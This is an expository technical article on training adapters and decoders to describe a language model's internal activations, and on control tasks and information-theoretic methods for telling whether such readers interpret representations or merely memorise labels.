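# Linear projections, MLP adapters and decoder fine-tuning for reading a language model's activations

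## How an activation is given to a language model, and which parts can be trained

An activation decoder is a language model that takes a vector from inside a target language model and describes it in words. Researchers build decoders to learn what the target model has represented partway through its computation, including things that never reach its output. The decoder can be a different model or a second run of the target model. Language models normally take words as input, so researchers have to adapt the vector, the decoder or both. The options range from multiplying the vector by a single number to retraining the whole decoder, and the choice affects how far readers can trust the descriptions.

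### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, the token's embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that many of the experiments use, an embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. A stack of 32 layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on every position separately. With h for the vector at one position, a layer computes

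- h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)
- h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. Nothing overwrites the old vector; each block adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is the value of this stream at one layer and one token position.

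The residual stream has the same width at every depth, so a vector from layer 19 can be inserted at layer 0 in place of an embedding, but its content may not suit the first layer. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for later layers. An activation from the middle of the model can therefore lie largely outside the dimensions that the first layer's input usually occupies.

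### A vector in place of a word

Language models can take input vectors that don't correspond to any word. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) froze a model, put a few trainable vectors called soft tokens in front of the ordinary embeddings, and trained only those. Five soft tokens have 20,480 parameters (trainable numbers) in the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. With 100 soft tokens, the frozen model matched a fully retrained one on a set of language-understanding tasks. A single soft token still gave strong results, so one trained vector that doesn't come from an activation can set a task for a large frozen model.

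Injection puts an activation into the decoder at the position of a placeholder token. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) prompts the decoder with the question "What is the meaning of 'X'?" and the start of a reply, which the decoder continues from the opening quotation mark of the definition. The method replaces the embedding of X with the activation at layer 0, so the decoder has to define the activation as if it were a word. Other methods inject at a later layer, so the earlier layers still process the placeholder itself.

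The earliest versions of this idea involve no training. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to interpret its own activations. The method repeated the placeholder five times, replaced each copy with the activation at layer 3 and asked for a summary of the message. In one test, the model had to identify from an activation which of two states an object in a text game was in. It was right roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A linear classifier trained on 100 examples did about as well.

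Part of any such description comes from the decoder continuing its own text. Given an activation that stands for Mount Everest, a model may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, though the part about tourism may not be encoded in the vector. Chen and colleagues therefore score each output word by taking its probability given the prompt, the preceding words and the activation, and subtracting its probability without the activation. A score near zero means the activation had almost no effect on the word's probability.

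*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalised the procedure. The framework lets the user choose the prompt, the position in it, the receiving model, the layer, and a function f that transforms the vector before it is injected. In the simplest case, f is the identity and the vector is unchanged. Applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later the king. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that computation after the injection can add information, so a correct description does not prove that the vector held all the information in it. The same caution applies to every later decoder.

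### The scale problem

The untrained methods often work only after the vector is multiplied by a suitable number α, so that f(h) = αh, and the right α is hard to find. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Self-explaining SAE features*, using Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Their vectors came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many features respond to one recognisable kind of text. Explanations of a feature contradicted one another when α was too low and became generic when it was too high, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words". The best α differed from feature to feature.

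Pepper and colleagues give an example, which they acknowledge is hand-picked, of a feature that responds to code for event handlers. With the untrained method, the feature's description was a small hill or mound of earth at scale 1, a device that detects and reports an event at scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3. To grade each description, they had a model write short texts that fit it and measured the percentage that activated the feature. The scores were 0, 17 and 3 percent, respectively. All three descriptions are fluent, and a reader who doesn't already know what the feature responds to cannot tell from the wording that they have little to do with the vector.

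Choosing the scale automatically helps somewhat. Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 explanations per feature at scales from 0 to 200, then ranked them by how uncertain the model was about the first word of its answer and how strongly the feature's direction showed up later in the model. The top three agreed with existing labels about 54 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the full set. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instead has a language model pick the scale whose list of output words is most coherent. Coherence is a weak guide if ungrounded output can be coherent too. Results can also vary for reasons other than scale. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), the average Patchscopes score on a Llama 3 model rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the runs went one after another instead of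 in parallel.

### Learning from vectors with known descriptions

The alternative is to learn f from a collection of vectors whose descriptions are already known. Pepper and colleagues use two kinds.

Most public SAEs come with a short label for each feature, which a language model wrote after seeing passages that activate the feature. One collection has 45,418 labelled features from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The labels are noisy. For example, an event-handler feature shares its label, about completing a code snippet, with 50 others.

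Topic vectors are the other kind. To make them, Pepper and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, took the layer-19 activation at the last token, and subtracted the average over all topics. The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information, and leaves mostly what distinguishes each topic from the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 17 descriptions per topic.

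Training then works as in any language model. The decoder receives the prompt with f(h) in the slot and assigns a probability to each token of the known description y, with the correct earlier tokens in view. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, f(h), y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A loss of 1.6 means that the decoder gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.2. The gradient of the loss passes back through the decoder to the trainable parameters.

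Held-out loss is the same loss measured on vectors not used in training. If it stays high while the training loss falls, the system has memorised which description goes with which vector, a failure known as lookup. Held-out loss is much less useful for detecting a system that has only learned the output prior, meaning the format, usual length and most common phrases of the descriptions. The held-out descriptions share these features with the training ones, so such a system improves on both sets without reading the activation any better.

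### From one number to the whole decoder

An adapter is a trained function f in front of the decoder. The table lists the options for an activation of d = 4,096 numbers. The adapters up to the MLP each output one soft token of the same width.

| What is trained | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scale only | αh | 1 |
| Scalar affine | αh + b | 4,097 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 64 | αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,385 |
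| Full-rank affine | Wh + b | 16,781,312 |
| MLP, hidden width 8,192 | W₂ GELU(W₁ LN(h) + b₁) + b₂ | about 67.1 million |
| Attention-based (Q-Former) | learned queries attend to projections of h | 163 to 483 million in one set of designs |
| LoRA on the decoder | W₀ + BA for each adapted matrix | 524,288 per 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 64 |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight of the decoder | about 8 billion for Llama-3.1-8B |

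A scalar affine adapter maps each activation h to αh + b, using the same scalar α and vector b for every activation. It has d + 1 parameters, where d is the dimension of the activation. If α is zero, the adapter reduces to a one-token soft prompt of the kind Lester and colleagues trained. The vector b can therefore encode instructions that apply to every description, while only αh varies between activations.

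The low-rank term lets the adapter treat some directions differently from others. Vᵀh measures how far the activation points along each of r learned directions, and U determines what each measurement adds to the soft token. U and V have d × r entries each, so r = 64 adds 524,288 parameters. A full-rank matrix W has d² entries and isn't limited to r directions, so it can map any direction to any other.

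MLP adapters put a nonlinear function between two matrices. The version in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) first normalises the activation (LN) and multiplies it by W₁. It then applies the GELU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and multiplies the result by W₂. By default, the hidden layer is twice as wide as the activation. Here that makes it 8,192 wide, and each of the two matrices has 33.6 million entries. The last matrix grows with the number of soft tokens, so the published MLP variants range from 99.7 million parameters for eight tokens to 1.04 billion for 128.

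The attention-based adapter comes from work on images. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) connected an image encoder to a frozen language model through a Q-Former, a 188-million-parameter transformer in which 32 learned query vectors gather information from the encoder's output. A linear layer then turns the results into soft tokens. An image encoder gives the queries hundreds of vectors to attend to, but an activation is a single vector, so *Universal Activation Verbalizer* first projects it into several slots (eight by default) and lets the queries attend to those. Every slot is a linear function of the same vector (up to normalisation), so the attention has less to select from than it does with an image. The practical advantage is that extra soft tokens require almost no extra resources.

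LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) changes the decoder, which all of the methods above leave alone. It freezes a d × k weight matrix W₀ and adds a trained product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the decoder begins as the original model. As r grows, LoRA applied to all the matrices approaches full fine-tuning, which updates every weight directly. The product BA resembles the low-rank term of an adapter, but LoRA acts on many matrices throughout the network. At rank 64, it adds 132.1 million parameters to the 4-billion-parameter decoder of *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. LoRA also affects how the decoder processes the question and its own earlier words, whereas an adapter controls only the contents of its slot.

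Designs often train both an adapter and the decoder. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a general form in which an adapter produces K soft tokens and LoRA tunes the decoder, whose original weights stay frozen. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) adds the vector to what is already at the chosen positions instead of replacing an embedding. Its adapter is affine, but the method passes on only the change that a feature causes in the adapter's output, so the constant b cancels.

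### Two meanings of "expressive"

A bigger adapter can be more expressive because it has a higher rank or because it is nonlinear. A linear map with a higher rank can redirect more directions independently. The low-rank term can redirect 64, and a full matrix can redirect all 4,096. At any rank, the map is still linear apart from the constant b. For any direction v, f(h + v) − f(h) = Wv, so adding v to the activation changes the soft token by Wv, whatever else the activation contains. Suppose one direction stands for "bank" and another for "river". An affine adapter can translate each and add the results, but it cannot add another vector only when both are present. The decoder has to compute any interaction between the two.

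A nonlinear adapter can compute that interaction itself, and it need not be large. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026), which decodes the output vectors of embedding models, uses an MLP with a hidden width of only 1,024. Between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions, such an MLP has about 8.4 million parameters, half as many as a full-rank affine map. The wider MLP in the table has more parameters than a full-rank affine map and can represent more functions. Because GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, a hidden width of 2d is enough to reproduce any affine map of the normalised activation, and the MLP can represent nonlinear functions as well.

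A full-rank affine map can memorise without any nonlinearity, because it can send 4,097 vectors in general position to any 4,097 soft tokens, as a lookup table would. A scalar affine map cannot do this, since the difference between two of its outputs is always α times the difference between the inputs. Pepper and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer small adapters, and they add that millions of trainable decoder weights leave more room for plausible descriptions with no basis in the activation. However, a frozen decoder may be unable to use information that is in the vector, and then a small adapter would understate what the target model represents. When a larger adapter or a retrained decoder gives better descriptions, it may therefore have extracted more from the activation, or it may have learned to write good descriptions without it.

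## Control tasks: how to tell whether a probe reads a representation or learns the task

Researchers faced this ambiguity with probes years before they trained language models to describe activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. When a probe is accurate, the activations may encode the property, or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples.

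### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising. They used activations from ELMo, an early recurrent language model, on the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English sentences. The real task was to predict each word's part-of-speech tag from a set of 45.

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag C(v) for every distinct word v in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely than rare ones. Every occurrence of v then carried the tag C(v), whatever the sentence. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, it was an adverb throughout the training and test data. Grammar is no help with such tags. A probe has to identify the word from its activation and recall the tag that came with it in training. Then

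selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The second real task was to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control version randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word.

Write h for a word's activation and g for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The probes were

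- linear: softmax(Ah + b)
- MLP-1: softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))
- MLP-2: softmax(W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁h)))
- bilinear, for tree edges only: softmax over positions j of hⱼᵀAhᵢ + b

With 1,000 units per hidden layer, MLP-1 had about 1.07 million parameters for tagging, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. The table gives accuracies in percent. Hewitt and Liang picked the tuned versions by hand for both high selectivity and high accuracy. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

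| Task and probe | Real | Control | Selectivity | Real, tuned | Control, tuned | Selectivity, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags, MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Tags, MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Edges, MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
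| Edges, MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

MLP-1 beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorising words. But the linear probe also got 71.2 percent of the random tags right, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorisation, just as it doesn't in full-rank affine adapters. Shrinking MLP-1's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags but cut its accuracy on the random ones by 12 points. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

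The results on tree edges make large probes harder to rule out. The MLPs were the most accurate probes on this task, and after tuning, MLP-2 still beat the bilinear probe by 1.8 points, though MLP-1 no longer did. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about trees, and that an MLP may sometimes be the right choice despite its low selectivity. A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers.

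The probes also made different mistakes. MLP-1 was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often mistagged the "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe did much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP had detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself. An MLP adapter could similarly combine "bank" and "river", and a reader would then wrongly conclude that the target model had combined them.

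### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone sees the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data can't fall below it:

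expected loss = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. It is never negative, so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A weak probe underestimates what the activations contain, and the bound gets closer as the probe improves. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, since no probe can extract information that the activations don't contain.

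Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. It gives each word a single tag, whereas real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters, and choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They question why memorisation should be penalised when learning a language involves so much of it. This objection also applies to activation decoders, because the direction in activation space that stands for "Everest" is arbitrary, and a trained adapter may have to learn many such links before it can read anything.

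Pimentel and colleagues point out that, by this argument, a perfect probe would measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about the model. A model computes its activations from the sentence without any randomness. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence is in principle recoverable from them, and they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Representations can still differ in how easily a probe can extract that information, but Pimentel and colleagues left it to others to define ease of extraction.

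Their experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They compared activations from BERT, another language model, with context-free word vectors in eleven languages, training 50 MLP probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For part-of-speech tags, BERT scored higher in only five languages. BERT's activations also identify the word, so they can't contain less information than the word vectors. Where BERT scored lower, even the best of the 50 probes had failed to extract some of the information in its activations.

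Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

expected loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A probe's loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well. Two adapters that receive the same activations have the same I(T; R) in the equation, so any difference in expected loss comes from how well each system has learned the mapping. The equation doesn't distinguish between learning a general translation and memorizing a list of cases.

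Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the control task with the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which keeps the real labels and degrades the representation. The errors of the two methods have nearly the same form. Zhu and Rudzicz report that the methods agree strongly across more than 10,000 probe settings, but the rank correlations are only 0.09 to 0.16. Correlations are about as low between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single method, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim.

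### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and their tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. A trained probe helps because she can encode a tag in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to that tag. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

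Voita and Titov count that cost in two ways. The variational code pays for the weights directly:

length = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. Weights that needn't be precise add few bits to the code. In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1 percent of the tags without a probe, she and Bob both train the same probe on those tags, and she uses it to encode the next 0.1 percent. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with blocks that roughly double in size. The code is short when a probe can pick up a regularity from a few examples.

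On ELMo's first contextual layer, MLP-2 reached 97.5 percent accuracy on real tags and 91.9 percent on random ones. The variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the context-free embeddings, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7), but the code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267. Across ten probe settings on those embeddings, the tasks were in the wrong order by accuracy in eight and by code length in none. The variational method also removes units that a probe doesn't need. On the first contextual layer, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags.

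An experimenter could apply the online code to adapters by tracking how fast the loss on new vectors falls as training vectors are added. An adapter that has learned a general translation should need few training vectors, while one that works as a lookup table needs to see every case. A pretrained decoder makes the code length harder to interpret, because Alice and Bob can both have a copy before they start. The code length then leaves out the language skills and facts already in the decoder's weights.

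### When the probe is a language model

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used a pretrained language model as its own probe. They gave a frozen GPT-2 a prefix of 200 trained soft tokens, followed by a sentence and the word to tag, and had it predict the tag as its next token. For comparison, they trained ordinary MLP and linear probes on GPT-2's activations. They then repeated all of this on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Because that copy has learned nothing about language, a probe that scores well on it must have learned the task itself.

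| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three by selectivity but best by the random-weights test, because on a GPT-2 with random weights it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58 percent). Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can memorise random labels. Prompting's accuracy on random tags fell from 74 to 8 percent when random weights replaced GPT-2's pretrained ones, so the pretrained model had supplied most of the ability to memorise them.

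The random-weights test also doesn't treat prompting and MLP probes equally. In prompting, GPT-2 is both the model under study and the reader, so randomising its weights destroys both, while an MLP probe remains intact. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in a random model may prevent the prefix from learning the task. Prompting may therefore score low because the reader no longer works, and not because it had been reading GPT-2's representations rather than learning the task.

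Activation decoders allow a cleaner test because the target model and the decoder run separately, even when they start as copies of one model. An experimenter can therefore randomise the target without changing the decoder. The control score is harder to interpret, because a decoder that learned to recall arbitrary facts during pretraining will probably memorise arbitrary pairs more easily. Its control score will then reflect that skill as well as the adapter's size, so control scores are most useful for comparing adapters that feed the same decoder.

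### A control task for descriptions

For a system trained on vectors h₁ … hₙ with descriptions y₁ … yₙ, a control task trains a fresh copy on the pairs (hᵢ, y_π(i)), where π is a fixed random reordering in which no vector keeps its own description. The vectors and texts are unchanged, and only the pairing is wrong. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes a training run on mismatched pairs of this kind.

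Testing such a system takes more care than testing a part-of-speech probe. Words recur, so a probe that has memorised the random tag of "dog" can apply it in new sentences. Many collections of activations contain each vector only once, so the adapter can't learn from training which swapped description a new vector was given. The control score will then be at its floor however large the adapter is.

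Some recent controls may reveal little about a probe's capacity to memorise. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D, and reported selectivity above 25 points at one position in the model and below 10 at another. If each question supplies one vector, no probe can be expected to beat 25 percent on unseen questions, so subtracting the control score only subtracts chance. The control is still useful for catching errors in the experiment. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang had already distinguished this kind of control, which gives random labels to single examples, from one that gives them to word types.

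One remedy is to score the control system on its training pairs, which shows how many arbitrary pairs it can store. Another is to use the same topics in training and testing. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 topics and five differently worded prompts for each, four for training and one for testing. In the control task, every Mount Everest vector gets the description of jazz, every jazz vector gets the description of Marie Curie, and so on. A grader then decides whether each output fits the assigned topic. The following percentages are invented.

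| System (invented numbers) | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, topics absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar affine adapter | 60 | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Full-rank affine adapter | 70 | 50 | 20 | 63 |
| MLP adapter and LoRA | 74 | 72 | 2 | 58 |

In this example the grader is lenient and accepts a vague description 30 percent of the time, so the scalar affine adapter has memorised nothing. The full-rank adapter gains 10 points on the real task and 20 on the control task. This lowers its selectivity, but 8 of the 10 points remain on new topics, where memorised pairs help little. Choosing an adapter by selectivity alone would have meant rejecting a real improvement. The MLP with LoRA adds 4 more points but loses 5 on new topics, which suggests that it relied on memorised pairs. Selectivity gave reason to suspect memorisation in both adapters, and the results on new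 topics showed the difference between them.

A control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves that position's success rate. A similar control for descriptions would swap mountains only with other mountains and scientists only with other scientists. Recognising the category would then help equally on the real and control tasks, so any remaining gap in performance would have to come from finer detail.

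### Three ways to succeed without reading

A decoder can produce good descriptions without reading what the target model has computed in at least three ways: lookup, the output prior, and applying its own knowledge to input text it recovers from the activation. The table gives scores, again invented, for four hypothetical systems that can each use only one strategy, with the same lenient grader as before. For the last column, each system is trained normally but receives another topic's activation at test time, and the grader still checks the output against the original topic.

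| Strategy (invented numbers) | Real task | Control task | Another topic's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads what the target computed | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| Lookup | 70 | 70 | 5 |
| Output prior | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Recovers the input text and uses its own knowledge | 70 | 30 | 5 |

The control task exposes lookup, because a system that stores pairs of activations and descriptions can store wrong pairs as well as right ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that the risk of lookup is greatest when the training set is small or uniform. Substituting another activation does not expose lookup, because a lookup system returns the other topic's description, and its score falls just as it would for a system that reads the activation.

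With an output prior, the score is the same on the real and control tasks, so selectivity is zero, as it would be for lookup. Changing the activation distinguishes a prior from lookup without retraining. If the score doesn't change, the activation wasn't contributing to it. A blank activation works similarly. For a scalar affine adapter, setting h to zero leaves only the bias b, so the output shows what the decoder writes from b alone. A larger system may produce nonsense from a blank vector, which would hide its prior. This is a reason to prefer a real activation from the wrong topic.

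*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a method that describes how fine-tuning has changed a model's activations. Each fine-tuned model in the test has one correct word that the description should mention. The method seemed to do especially well on the models whose words were "book" and "song", but it also used these words when describing models for which they were wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40 percent of such mismatched descriptions.

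Classifiers can also exploit common answers, but a control task is often enough to detect this. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied ten cases in which adding a vector to a model's activations made the model perform a task, although its output layer couldn't decode the answer from any intermediate layer. An MLP probe with a control task found the answer in five of them. On a task about the colours of objects, the control rejected six apparent successes. The probes had put the right answer in their top ten more than 82 percent of the time by learning which colours are common.

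In the second table, the system that recovers the input text has the same scores as the one that reads the answer from the activation. Suppose the target model receives "The author of *Pride and Prejudice* was born in the year". A decoder might recover this sentence from the activation, supply 1775 from its own memory, and report that the activation represents 1775. The target may not have worked out the year at that layer, or at all. The control task doesn't detect this error, because nobody can deduce a swapped answer from the sentence. Substituting another activation doesn't detect it either, because the decoder then recovers a different sentence and gives a different answer.

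Pimentel and colleagues' result about recovering sentences implies that this route is possible in principle whenever activations differ between inputs. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found the problem severe and widespread in existing decoders. Detecting it requires a comparison with the input text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for classifiers by training them on counts of short letter sequences from the text instead of on activations. Such counts would be too weak a baseline for a decoder that has stored facts such as Jane Austen's birth date. The fair comparison is with a language model that has stored the same facts, receives the text itself and answers the same questions.

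## Linear adapters of increasing size in front of a frozen model

Freezing the decoder and changing only the adapter isolates the effect of the adapter's size. Pepper and colleagues did this with twelve adapters, ranging from zero to 16.8 million parameters, and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and decoder. Every adapter was linear apart from a constant. The largest performed best on topic vectors, but on SAE features it did worse than an adapter with about a thirtieth as many parameters.

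### Twelve adapters, two kinds of vector

The SAE features came from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Pepper and colleagues pooled two dictionaries from layer 19, with about 32,000 and 131,000 features, and took the labels from a public website. They rescaled every vector to length 1, so an adapter could learn only from its direction. Each training text was a label followed by a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn marker, so the soft token also had to make the frozen model stop.

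The topic vectors went through the same procedure. The split was 44,673 topics for training and 4,964 held out, according to the project page by Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026). The table shows the held-out loss of each adapter on both kinds of vector.

| Adapter | Parameters | SAE features | Topic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: h | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| Scale only: αh | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
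| Scalar affine: αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 4 | 37,000 | 1.694 | 1.293 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 16 | 135,000 | 1.637 | 1.247 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 64 | 528,000 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 256 | 2.1 million | 1.622 | 1.195 |
| Rank 4 only: UVᵀh + b | 37,000 | 2.002 | 1.811 |
| Rank 16 only | 135,000 | 1.766 | 1.415 |
| Rank 64 only | 528,000 | 1.646 | 1.247 |
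| Rank 256 only | 2.1 million | 1.642 | 1.217 |
| Full-rank affine: Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

On SAE features, the untrained identity map gave the correct label tokens a geometric mean probability of under 1 percent. The scalar affine adapter raised this to 17 percent, and adding the rank-64 term raised it to 20 percent. Most of the improvement came from the bias b, which sets a default answer style.

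Most of the reduction in loss requires little information from the activation. Without the αh term, the rank-4 adapter's soft token depends on only four numbers computed from h, yet the loss is 2.002, far closer to the best result than to the scale-only adapter's 4.543. Adding αh lowers the loss to 1.694. This reduction of 0.31 is larger than any further gain from increasing the rank, so the frozen model can evidently use many directions of the activation without a learned translation. At rank 256, adding αh lowers the loss by only 0.02.

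Pepper and colleagues list a single random seed, so small differences, such as the 0.003 between ranks 64 and 256 on SAE features, deserve little weight.

### In what sense the full-rank adapter overfits

The full-rank adapter reached a loss of 0.64 on the SAE features it was trained on, which corresponds to a probability of about 53 percent per token. On held-out features its loss was 1.743, or 17.5 percent per token. Pepper and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. The adapter does overfit in that it fits its training labels far better than new ones and does worse on held-out features than some smaller adapters. Its held-out loss is 0.124 higher than the rank-64 variant's and 0.049 higher than that of a variant with only 37,000 parameters, but it is still 0.044 lower than the scalar affine adapter's.

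A full matrix can equal αI + UVᵀ for any α, U and V (I is the identity matrix), so it can reproduce each of the other eleven adapters exactly. Its worse result therefore can't be caused by a lack of expressive power. Training on a limited set of noisy labels led it to a worse solution.

During the first pass through the data, every training pair is new to the adapter, so training and held-out loss stay about equal. Even so, the full-rank adapter ended that pass with a loss of 1.691, compared with 1.661 for the scalar affine plus low-rank adapter. The smaller adapter kept improving until the third pass, but the full-rank one did not. Its best held-out loss, about 1.7, roughly matched the final result of the rank-4 variant, so stopping early helps only partly. Pepper and colleagues also found that the full-rank adapter overfitted about equally whether they reshuffled the data on every pass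 or kept it in a fixed order.

The training recipe may have contributed. Pepper and colleagues list one learning rate, 0.01, for their Llama-8B adapters, and their optimiser, AdamW, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. One step can therefore shift a coordinate of b by about 0.01. Each output coordinate of a full-rank map is a sum of 4,096 products, so one step can shift it by up to 0.64 for an input of length 1 if all the changes push the same way. The same learning rate thus lets the large adapter change its outputs much faster. The recipe also includes weight decay, which pulls the entries of W towards zero. Given how much the αh term helped, a penalty that pulled W towards a multiple of the identity would suit this problem better and might have brought the full-rank adapter closer to the rank-64 one.

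### Topic vectors favour the largest adapter

With topic vectors, each increase in adapter size beyond scalar affine lowered the held-out loss, down to 1.160 for the full-rank adapter. The rank-64 adapter achieved about 78 percent of the full-rank adapter's improvement over scalar affine with 3 percent of its parameters.

Pepper and colleagues also let the decoder write its own descriptions. They converted each one into a vector with a text-embedding model and searched an index of about 50,000 topics, each represented by its title and descriptions. With the full-rank adapter, the right topic came first for 82.9 percent of descriptions of held-out topics (recall@1), compared with 0.04 percent for the untrained method. Trying six scales and keeping the best raises this to 93.7 percent, but choosing the best requires knowing the topic, so a user with an unknown vector should expect something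 nearer 83 percent.

Lookup cannot easily explain this result. The adapter has no stored description for a held-out topic, and if it returned the description of the nearest training topic, it would name the wrong topic and usually fail at recall@1. The extra capacity must have gone into a translation that works for new vectors. That translation may still recover only the topic's name, which was in the prompt.

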